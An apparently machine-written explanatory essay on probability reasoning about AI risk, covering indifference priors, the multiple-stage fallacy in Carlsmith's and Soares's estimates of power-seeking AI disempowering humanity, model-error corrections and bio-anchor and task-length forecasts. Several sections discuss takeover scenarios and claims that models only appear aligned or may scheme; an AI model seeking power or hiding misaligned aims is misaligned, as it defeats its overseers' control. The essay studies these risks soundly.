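A defender can say that Cowen was judging the value of a certain kind of argument, not estimating a probability. Suppose that 90% of people who think about AI for long enough would become gloomy if it were very dangerous, and 80% would if it weren't. Becoming gloomy is then weak evidence of danger, because it multiplies the odds by only 90/80. Someone who began with a 10% credence that AI is very dangerous should end at about 11%. On this reading, Cowen can ignore a long chain of argument without committing a fallacy.

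But under this advice, people should stay near their starting estimate, whatever it was. Someone who began at 50% should end at 53%. When Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility", he is choosing a starting estimate, and the unreliability of long arguments doesn't justify a low one. The calculation also treats the mood an argument produces as the only evidence. If the argument's steps hold up when checked, they may justify a larger change.

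Another defence is that Cowen was comparing courses of action. Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, reports Cowen's complaint that replies such as Alexander's neither reasoned historically nor dealt with China. The complaint about China is fair, since Alexander's reply doesn't discuss it. But choosing between American and Chinese AI, or between going ahead and holding back, requires some view of how each would turn out. Cowen has such a view, because he expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably. If no one can foresee even the medium-term effects of AI, Cowen can't either, and if his reason is that fire and printing were successes, he is using a base rate again.

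Aschenbrenner agrees with him that the calm period may be over and that the good will probably outweigh the bad, but still wants a huge effort on alignment and independent checks on powerful models before their release. Even if things can't stay as they are, people have to decide how to go ahead.

Aschenbrenner adds that Cowen has been too agnostic before. A year earlier, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had said that AGI could come soon, and Cowen replied that such forecasts made his head hurt. AI then progressed quickly, as some of the people building it had expected, and several of them now worry about controlling it. Their correct forecast suggests that "no one can foresee those futures" is too sweeping. But they had already seen AI systems improve as they grew larger, and have never seen one escape control and kill everyone, so their forecast is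 weaker evidence that they can foresee a catastrophe.

More recently, Cowen has made definite predictions. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces a summary of a talk in which he expects no mass unemployment and, because of human bottlenecks, a rise in annual economic growth only from about 2% to about 2.5%. Alexander had asked for a specific case like this, though about extinction rather than growth. The forecast may be wrong, but it relies on a claim about how economies work rather than on ignorance.

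In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen challenges people who worry about AI to buy put options, which pay out if share prices fall far enough. Tom Chivers had objected that AI will most likely boost the economy, and that if it kills everyone the winnings will be useless. Cowen answers that most disasters would include a frightening stage when the worriers could sell their options. He suggests that they don't buy them because, deep down, they realize AI "really won't be that bad after all". Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that worriers mostly expect AI to be enormously powerful, so they have advised him to buy shares in companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia. Either way, the worriers' investments are much better evidence about what they believe than about what AI will do.

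The philosopher Carissa Véliz combines agnosticism with a preference for low figures in a different way. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her as saying that predictions about AI are all over the place "because we are clueless". One group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. A study involving 89 superforecasters, people with better than average forecasting records, put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.38%. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer. Their records are a reason to trust them, even though those records can't include any extinctions, and if Véliz accepts that reason, she isn't completely clueless.

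### Is 50% the neutral answer?

Alexander says that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, we should give it a probability of 50%, and illustrates this with the question "are bloxors greeblic?", in which both odd words are invented. There is a good argument for the rule. If we know nothing about a statement, we know nothing about its negation either, so we have no reason to think one more likely than the other. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so each should get one half. (People who represent agnosticism by a range can treat the two alike without choosing a single number.)

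This applies the principle of indifference, under which we give each of *n* possibilities a probability of 1/*n* when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works well for dice because we know that a die has six similar faces. In other cases, someone has to decide what counts as one possibility, and ignorance provides no basis for that decision.

Suppose that every bloxor is greeblic, mimbly or trosk, and never more than one of these, and that we have no idea which kind the next one will be. If each kind gets 50%, the total is 150%. Edgington's Mary made the same mistake about the three horses. Alexander can reply that once we know there are three kinds we are no longer totally uncertain, and should switch to one third. But we nearly always know something of this sort about real questions. AI might cause human extinction, leave fewer people than there are now, or leave at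 least as many. With two possibilities, extinction or no extinction, the principle gives extinction 50%. With these three it gives 33%, and with a hundred scenarios it gives 1%. (Alexander's own 33% doesn't come from counting.)

Alexander rejects the argument about a hundred futures because it assumes that the scenarios are equally specific and equally likely, but the 50% rule makes the same assumption about a list of two. The rule also gives absurd results when one claim includes another. If "AI will cause human extinction" and "AI will cause human extinction by 2040" both get 50%, there is no chance that it will happen after 2040. Alexander is right that uncertainty alone can't justify a low figure, but it can't justify 50% either. And as Gyges argued, counting possible minds can't justify a high figure.

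### Spreading ignorance over a century

Suppose we are certain that an event will happen between 1 and 100 years from now but have no idea when. The obvious neutral choice is to treat every year as equally likely. The chance that it happens within *t* years is then (*t* − 1) ÷ 99, which is about 9% for ten years.

But perhaps we don't even know whether to think in years or in decades. It then seems neutral to give every doubling of the wait the same probability, so that one to two years is as likely as two to four, or fifty to a hundred. This means spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time. The chance that the event happens within *t* years is now log *t* ÷ log 100. For ten years that is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%.

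We could also think about speed. Suppose the event will happen when people finish a certain amount of work, and that they complete the same share of it each year, somewhere between 1% and 100%. If every pace in that range is equally likely, the chance that they complete at least 10% a year, and so finish within ten years, is 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or 91%.

| Chance that the event happens within | Even over years | Even over the logarithm of the wait | Even over the yearly pace |
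|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1% | 15% | 51% |
| 5 years | 4% | 35% | 81% |
| 10 years | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 50 years | 49% | 85% | 99% |

Three people who know exactly the same thing about the event could each use a different one of these three spreads. The first would say the event probably won't happen for decades, the second that it has an even chance of happening within ten years, and the third that it will almost certainly happen within ten years.

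Statisticians often favour the logarithmic spread when they don't know a quantity's order of magnitude, partly because it gives the same answer whether they apply it to the wait or the pace. But the result depends heavily on the limits. If the event could happen as early as next month, the chance that it comes within ten years rises from 50% to 68%. If the minimum stays at one year but the maximum is a thousand, the chance falls to 33%.

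The logarithmic spread also needs a fixed starting date. A forecaster who redraws it every year, always from 1 to 100 years ahead, will always give the event a 50% chance of happening within a decade. If they draw it once and ten years pass without the event, they should give it only a 30% chance of happening in the next ten years.

People do argue about AI in this way. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The basic argument for AI safety* claims that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter objects that each of the possible decades in which it might arrive has only a very small chance. This objection treats all decades alike, as in the first spread, so it requires choosing a last one. If superintelligence is certain to arrive within 500 years, an even spread gives the first five years a 1% chance, which is the post's minimum.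 Allowing thousands of years would give a much lower figure. With no last decade, an even spread is impossible, because any probability above zero, repeated for endless decades, would eventually add up to more than 1. Tsvi's advice to spread expectations for AGI widely also involves choosing a scale.

Ignorance about when AGI will arrive is therefore no reason to expect it soon or late, and ignorance about the outcome is no reason to expect safety or doom. People need some knowledge of AI to prefer one spread of probabilities to another. For example, a forecaster who thinks that progress depends mainly on computing power, and that companies can't keep expanding it at today's rate for long, has a reason to put extra probability on the next few years. A forecaster who thinks that AGI still needs an idea of a kind that researchers find only once in several decades has a reason to expect a longer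 wait.

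## Whether splitting an argument into steps gives a fair estimate

People who know something about a question often split their reasoning into steps, give each step a probability and multiply. If a conclusion needs five steps, and each is 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold is 33%. At 90% a step, it is 59%. Someone can therefore think every step very likely and still think there is a large chance that at least one fails.

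For three steps, the product rule is

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*),

and longer arguments add a term for each step. The rule follows from applying the definition of conditional credence at each step. Jane's sum of doubts gives only a worst case, but the product is exact, because the conditional terms take account of how the steps depend on each other.

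Multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each given the earlier ones, gives the chance that all of them hold. The conclusion is at least that likely if the steps together guarantee it, and at most that likely if it needs every step.

Splitting an argument into steps can turn moderate doubts into great confidence. Six steps at 50% each have a 1.6% chance of all happening, so a person with no firm view about any of them would be 98% sure that at least one will fail. People who estimate the risk from AI have argued for years about whether such confidence is reasonable.

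### Six premises about power-seeking AI

In April 2021, Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that by 2070 humanity would permanently lose power to AI systems it could not control. He had in mind systems that outdo the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a credence on the supposition that the earlier ones were true. Soares later gave quick figures of his own in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

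| Premise, supposing those above it are true | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power against people's wishes but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
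| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on the exact number. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and his lowest and highest plausible figures for the premises gave overall estimates of about 1% and 40%. In May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Anyone who now takes the first two premises for granted gets about 10% from his original figures for the other four.

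A reader commenting on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which the reader thought was an awful lot.

People often contrast Carlsmith's 5% with a figure of 77% from Soares. That figure comes from a shorter version of the argument with three premises: the systems become feasible, safe ones prove much harder to build, and unsafe ones cause the catastrophe. Carlsmith gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, while Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%. Soares's answer fell by eight points when he went from three premises to six, even though he hadn't changed his mind about AI.

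The widest gaps in the table concern how hard safe systems are to build and whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a complete loss of power. If Carlsmith replaced only those two figures with Soares's, his estimate would rise from 5% to 27%.

Carlsmith thinks that developers might make a lot of progress by training systems against any power-seeking they can observe, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. Soares expects making AI safe to take longer than the time between one team having a sufficiently capable system and someone deploying one, though he doesn't think it has to be extraordinarily hard. He also expects teams under pressure to release systems with obvious faults.

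Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so people would rarely get a warning. He also thinks people would fail to act on a warning if they got one, and predicts that even after the coronavirus pandemic, governments won't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but noted that the public reacted strongly to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

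### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also thinks that the method itself pushed Carlsmith's figure down. Yudkowsky calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy, and Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his account of it. According to Yudkowsky, people make three mistakes when they multiply their way through a list:

- They don't update enough on the supposition that the earlier steps have come true.
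- They avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a long enough list can make anything look improbable. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more steps.
- They ignore other routes by which the outcome could happen without every step on the list.

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, the editor of the data journalism site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver described "six stages of doom" awaiting Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. Morris (2016) reports that Silver's team at first gave Trump a 2% chance, and that Silver put it at only 12% or 13% in January 2016. Trump won the nomination. Giving Trump a 52% chance at each of the six stages and multiplying is enough to produce a figure of about 2%.

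Yudkowsky suspected that when Silver thought about the later stages, he still pictured Trump as a weak candidate who would struggle to collect delegates. Silver should have pictured a Trump who had just won all the earlier stages, and who would therefore probably be much stronger than he had supposed.

Trump's victory doesn't by itself show that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. But Silver agreed that 2% was too low. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the community site MetaFilter, quotes him as saying that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". So even in the best-known example of the fallacy, the right answer was still fairly low by Silver's own account.

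### One estimate worked twice

Suppose a candidate must also get through six stages. A forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the candidate is a strong campaigner and an 80% chance that the candidate is a weak one. A strong campaigner would have a 90% chance of getting through each stage, and a weak one would have a 40% chance. The candidate's chance of getting through the first stage is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%.

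A forecaster who uses 50% for all six stages overlooks that each success is evidence that the candidate is strong. The 50% chance of passing the first stage includes 18 percentage points from the possibility that the candidate is strong. After one success, the chance that the candidate is strong is therefore 0.18 ÷ 0.50, or 36%. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing the next stage and any other candidate has a 40% chance, so the chance of another success is 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.4, or 58%.

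| Stage | Careless estimate | Chance that the candidate is strong, after getting this far | Careful estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% | 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 56% | 68% |
| 4 | 50% | 74% | 77% |
| 5 | 50% | 86% | 83% |
| 6 | 50% | 94% | 87% |
| All six | 1.6% | | 11% |

The two forecasters start with the same beliefs and use the same six stages, but the careful one's estimate of the candidate's chance is seven times the other's.

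In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith concluded that if several steps depend on one underlying fact, such as whether Trump is a really effective campaigner, that fact should be a premise of its own. In the example, the candidate has a 20% chance of being strong, and a strong candidate has a 53% chance of getting through all six stages, which gives 10.6%. The chance that the candidate is weak but still gets through them all adds 0.3 points, so the total is again about 11%.

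For AI, it is less clear what underlying fact would link the premises. Carlsmith thought that when AI arrives, how hard it is to make safe and how well society responds are largely unrelated. But he suggested that AI might improve very suddenly, or that Yudkowsky might be right about things in general, and either would make several premises more likely together. Soares argued similarly that the future usually surprises people. If it follows the first steps on a list someone wrote in advance, that person probably understood something, and the remaining steps deserve more confidence.

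Carlsmith accepted part of this. He said he was thinking of revising his probability that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a complete loss of power, because the two might be more closely linked than he had allowed. But his figures for the first three premises multiply to 21%, so his estimate could not rise above that even if he became certain of the other three. To get near 77%, he would also have to change his mind about when capable AI will arrive or how hard it is to make safe.

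### Middling figures and missing routes

Soares noticed that someone who gives every premise 50% will get 1.6% from six premises and 12.5% from three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the length of the list. Soares's own answer fell from 77% to 69%, which is some evidence that the effect is real. But Carlsmith's figures ranged from 40% to 95%, and he gave reasons for each, so the length of the list can't be the whole explanation.

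The same habit can also make a disaster look likely. Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines someone who splits human survival over the next hundred years into a hundred steps, one for each year. Knowing nothing in particular about 2093, this person thinks 99% sounds reasonable for that year and for each of the others. Since 0.99 to the hundredth power is about 0.37, they end up with a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. With 99.9% for each year, they would have got about 10%. Hardly anyone can tell 99% from 99.9% when thinking about a single distant year. They would do better to estimate the risk for the whole century and then check what it implies for each year.

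Missing routes matter less in Carlsmith's case. He said from the start that his product was a lower bound, since an AI could seize power even if, for example, someone had built it out of scientific curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. He guessed that such cases would add a percentage point or two, and doubted that they made up as much as half the total risk. Even if they did, the total would be only about 10%.

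### The case for splitting

The product rule is a theorem, so using it can't be a fallacy. The three mistakes Yudkowsky describes concern what to put into the rule or how to interpret the result. Refusing to split an argument doesn't prevent them, because someone who guesses the final probability directly may overlook how many things have to happen. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone assessing that prediction ought to consider its parts and multiply.

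Kaufman defends the method from his experience of estimating the chances of cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Yudkowsky had called his estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman answers that he made each step conditional on the earlier ones, found no important alternative route, and wanted cryonics to work. He concedes that an early version had so many catch-all categories for "other" problems that together they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

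He adds that online businesses routinely multiply together the shares of visitors who complete each step towards a purchase, and that this predicts sales much better than guessing the total. This is good evidence for splitting when people can measure the steps. It is weaker evidence about AI, because nobody has a record of how often a trillion-dollar AI disaster grows into something worse.

For a question like that, splitting the argument is more useful for locating a disagreement than for settling it. The figures 5% and 77% show only that Carlsmith and Soares disagree, while their step-by-step figures show that they should discuss testing, deadlines and how governments react to accidents, and could spend less time on whether losing all power would be a catastrophe. This works only if both people mean the same thing by each step. Soares admitted that he was using his own, broader idea of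 a dangerous system, so some of their disagreement may appear under the wrong premise.

### Five ways to escape

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived the dispute with *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The review lists five ways people could avoid losing everything to AI that doesn't share their aims, and Harms reproduces its estimate.

| Way to escape, supposing those above it fail | Chance that it works |
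|---|---|
| People never build superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% |
| More sophisticated methods make them safe | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog calls a risk of that size insane, encourages readers to work on alignment, and separately puts the risk from people misusing AI at 8%.

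In the review, Bentham's Bulldog anticipates the charge of committing the multiple-stage fallacy, and replies that each figure is already conditional on the earlier escapes having failed and that AI differs from the Trump case. If Trump got through three stages, he would very likely get through the rest, but if ordinary training fails, better methods may still succeed.

Harms replies in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that calling a figure conditional isn't enough. The review's reasons for optimism about more sophisticated methods include training an AI in many different environments and reading its written reasoning for signs of scheming. Harms thinks the review has already counted much of this in favor of ordinary training. But the step about more sophisticated methods assumes that ordinary training has failed, which should make similar methods look less promising.

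Harms suggests merging the two escapes into one with a 91% chance of working, since the chance that both fail is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. This leaves the total at 2.6% but makes the claim easier to judge, because someone who readily gives each escape a 70% chance may hesitate to give the combination 91%. If Bentham's Bulldog, after properly imagining that ordinary training has failed, gave more sophisticated methods only a 40% chance, the total would double to 5.2%.

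Better conditioning on the later escapes couldn't resolve the disagreement, though. The figures for never building superintelligence and for ordinary training leave only a 27% chance of needing any other escape. Even if all the others were certain to fail, the risk would be no higher than that, far below what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about ordinary training. Harms agrees, and traces it to whether existing models are already aligned. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that models such as Claude are, whereas Harms thinks they only look friendly because they are too weak to do serious harm.

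### Splitting the hopeful story

Carlsmith tried to guard against bias by rewording his premises as ways things could go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares objected that this was the same calculation in reverse, because one step going right was still enough to avoid catastrophe. Eli Lifland made a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He thought risk estimates might come out too low because Carlsmith had asked what it would take to avoid a catastrophe, rather than what it would take to reach a state where one was extremely unlikely.

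Soares then split survival into steps instead. He supposed that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and are competent to deal with it. Someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares didn't endorse these figures, but used them to show that modest doubts about each step make whichever outcome is split up look unlikely. People therefore look nearly safe if that outcome is catastrophe, and probably doomed if it is survival.

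Carlsmith answered that survival doesn't strictly require all three conditions. People might survive with less than twenty years' warning, for example, or mediocre researchers might solve an easy problem. If so, 22.5% is not an upper limit on the chance of survival. If the three conditions together are enough for survival, 22.5% is a lower limit, just as 5% is a lower limit on the chance of catastrophe.

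Someone who accepts every figure in both lists could consistently put the risk of catastrophe anywhere from 5% to 77.5%, because the lists together account for only 27.5% of the probability. The other 72.5% belongs to futures that neither list describes, and the person would have to think about those futures to narrow the range.

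## Premises that cannot yet be tested

Carlsmith and Soares could do every multiplication in their lists correctly and still be wrong, because a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this point to disasters that scientists consider extremely unlikely. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report contains no serious mistake. Its writers are fallible, and among a billion arguments that looked sound, many would have hidden flaws.

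The problem is worse when people can get little decisive evidence about a premise before the event they are forecasting. Forecasters can't remove that doubt, but they can work out how much it affects their forecast.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The report provides only P(*X* given *A*), which is one in a billion. The total probability P(*X*) is that figure multiplied by P(*A*), plus a second term, P(*X* given not-*A*) × P(not-*A*). Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, while the first is about one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes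 from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Lowering the report's figure from one in a billion to one in ten billion would hardly change the total.

The hardest number to estimate is P(*X* given not-*A*). If an argument for safety contains a mistake, we have to go back to what we would have thought without the argument, but the mistake isn't itself evidence of danger. If we would still have said one in a billion, the mistake makes no difference, but if we would have said one in ten, the total probability of *X* rises to one in ten thousand. Some people worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way it could, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out.

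A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may be too low even for published science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Mistakes can enter in three places:

- The background theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
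- The model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but neglected the reactions of one form of lithium. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
- The calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

In 1999, physicists put the chance that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere was 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although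 anyone able to consider the question must be on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and got an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion seems to have been right despite the flaw.

A second, independent argument for safety helps. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

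The correction matters most for extreme probabilities. Ord and colleagues note that it might raise an estimate of 10% to 10.001%, but could double one of 0.001%. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader discussing an essay by Barnett and colleagues put the chance that one being will dominate all others within ten years below 0.001%, and called this upper limit a guess. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the reader's picture of AI is badly wrong, and a 1% chance of domination if it is. That possibility alone adds 0.05 percentage points, fifty times the reader's limit.

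Doubt about whether an argument is sound also lowers estimates that are close to certainty. Suppose someone would put the risk of catastrophe at 99% if a certain argument is sound, and at 20% otherwise. If they think the argument has an 80% chance of being sound, their credence in catastrophe should be 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or about 83%. To be 90% confident of catastrophe, they would have to be about 89% sure that the argument is sound.

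### Comparing AI with the brain

In 2020, nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast its arrival anyway in *Draft report on AI timelines*, using a method now known as "biological anchors" that spreads the uncertainty across several comparisons with living things. Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains how the method produced a date.

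1. Guess how many arithmetical operations the training would take. Some of Cotra's guesses started from the computing power of a human brain and varied with how far ahead the AI had to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another guess was all the computation that animals' brains had performed during evolution. Each guess is an "anchor", and Cotra gave each a weight.
2. Estimate how fast the computation available for training is growing. This depends on how much companies spend, how cheap computing becomes and how much better algorithms get. Because a better algorithm achieves the same result with fewer operations, the combined figure is called effective compute.
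3. Find when the available amount will reach the required amount. With the weights for the different anchors, this gives a probability for each year.

The median was around 2050. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called the method the best available way to make a best guess, but admitted that it had little history.

In a simplified version, the date depends on how much compute transformative AI needs and how fast effective compute grows. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. If transformative AI needs 10³⁵, or 10¹² times as many, and effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the wait is 12 ÷ log₁₀ *g* years. The table compares growth of 3.6 times a year, which Alexander says the report expected, with growth of 10.7 times a year, which he takes from later data.

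| How much more compute AI needs than GPT-3 | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ times | 2038 | 2030 |
| 10¹² times | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10¹⁴ times | 2045 | 2034 |

Changing the requirement by a factor of 10,000 moves the date by seven years at the slower rate and four at the faster. Changing the growth rate moves it by eight to eleven years. Much of the argument about the report concerned the anchors, which people found strange, but the growth rate affected the date more.

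### An answer outside the set

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with a long essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works", which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* discusses. He thought the anchors had no real connection to what AI would need. If none of the guesses is near the truth, no way of weighting them will help. He also expected researchers to find a quite different way of building AI. No steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent a change that large, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could in 1920. Since researchers would be looking for such a method, he thought the report's dates were too late.

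According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all of them significantly underestimated the computation needed. That 10% allowed only for transformative AI coming later than every anchor implied, while Yudkowsky thought it would come sooner.

The argument resumed in December 2025, when Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the forum LessWrong. He believed that Open Philanthropy had based its funding on a median timeline of 30 years and a low estimate of the risk. One commenter with some inside knowledge agreed that these were roughly its views around 2020, but denied that it had set out to promote them. Others said that staff had deliberately funded work suited to shorter timelines.

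People in the discussion also disagreed about how well the forecast had done. Its defenders pointed out that it had predicted a billion-dollar training run by 2025, whereas in 2022 a group of superforecasters had expected the largest run of 2030 to cost only $100 million. They also noted that in 2017 Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, so his own timeline might prove too short.

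Daniel Kokotajlo recalled replacing the numbers he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that they started with an intuition and then looked for numbers to match. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that intuition still played a central part. Both can be right, because people can use a model with adjustable numbers to learn what their beliefs imply without gaining independent evidence for the date.

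In a retrospective two months later, Alexander wrote that Cotra got most of the difficult things right, including the importance of computing power and the huge growth in spending on it, but that one number caused most of the forecast's error. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, but they improved by about 200% a year. The estimate relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. That is a gain of about 68% a year, and Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Later research found that such gains can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Cotra had acknowledged that this part of the model received the least attention.

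If Alexander is right, the report's main error was in a number it included, and Yudkowsky was right about the direction for a reason that hasn't yet been confirmed. Alexander does credit him with a good "either way" argument, that AI would arrive before 2050 either because existing methods worked quickly or because researchers found better ones. So far, the first of these seems to be happening.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this is too kind to the report. Averaging works well when several methods measure the same thing with random error. Suppose someone estimates the number of car dealerships in the United States by multiplying five guesses, each too high or too low by a factor of about two. Some errors will cancel, and the answer will typically be wrong by a factor of four to five. But if one guess is unrelated to the truth, the answer will be too, and averaging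 it with other guesses from the same source won't fix it. The post cites the evolution anchor as a warning, because over 90% of the computation it counts took place in nematode worms.

Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if we keep only the most plausible anchor. The post compares this to an economist who gives a sensible central forecast for growth, along with a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance of gifts from aliens. The extremes may cancel out, but a prime minister would still wonder how the economist arrived at the rest of the forecast.

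This is a fair reason to look harder at the other anchors, though it doesn't show they were wrong. The post also says a recent advance, letting AI models do more computation while they answer a question, is the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander thinks it was too small to explain the forecasting model's error. They could settle part of this disagreement by agreeing on how large a change must be to count as a new way of building AI, which would have been easier to do fairly in 2021.

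### How the length of tasks grows

The timelines forecast that Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote for Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, depended partly on a different kind of untested premise. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had measured the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate, defining length as the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025, it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To predict a date from this trend, a forecaster has to assume how long a task AI must be able to do and how quickly that length will grow until then.

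If growth is exponential, every doubling takes the same time, *d*, so *n* doublings take *n* × *d*. In the faster version that Lifland and Jurkovic considered, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Then *n* doublings take

*d* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = *d* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1.

The total time for *n* doublings is never more than 10 × *d*, where *d* is the time the first doubling takes, however large *n* becomes. If the first doubling takes six months, the curve reaches tasks of unlimited length within five years, whereas an exponential curve never does.

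Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person an hour, and the next doubling of task length takes six months. The table shows how long it would take for AI to do tasks that take a person one working year (11 doublings) and 33 working years (16 doublings).

| Time each doubling takes | A working year | 33 working years | Unlimited length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 5.5 years | 8.0 years | Never |
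| 5% less | 4.3 years | 5.6 years | 10 years |
| 10% less | 3.4 years | 4.1 years | 5 years |
| 20% less | 2.3 years | 2.4 years | 2.5 years |

In June 2025, the blogger titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* objected that the faster curve builds in much of its conclusion. The curve must reach infinity by a fixed date, so it makes surprisingly little difference how capable AI is today. Suppose AI in the example above could only do tasks a thousandth as long, about 3.5 seconds. It would need ten extra doublings to reach a working year, which would add five years on the exponential curve but only one on the curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. People can only measure current systems, and on the faster curve that evidence has much less influence on the date.

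The critique also argued that the authors' curve fitted the past record poorly, and that several quite different curves would fit the same few measurements. If growth is exponential and each doubling takes six months, four doublings take 24 months. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 20.6 months. These two curves are hard to tell apart with a noisy measure, but they soon give very different forecasts.

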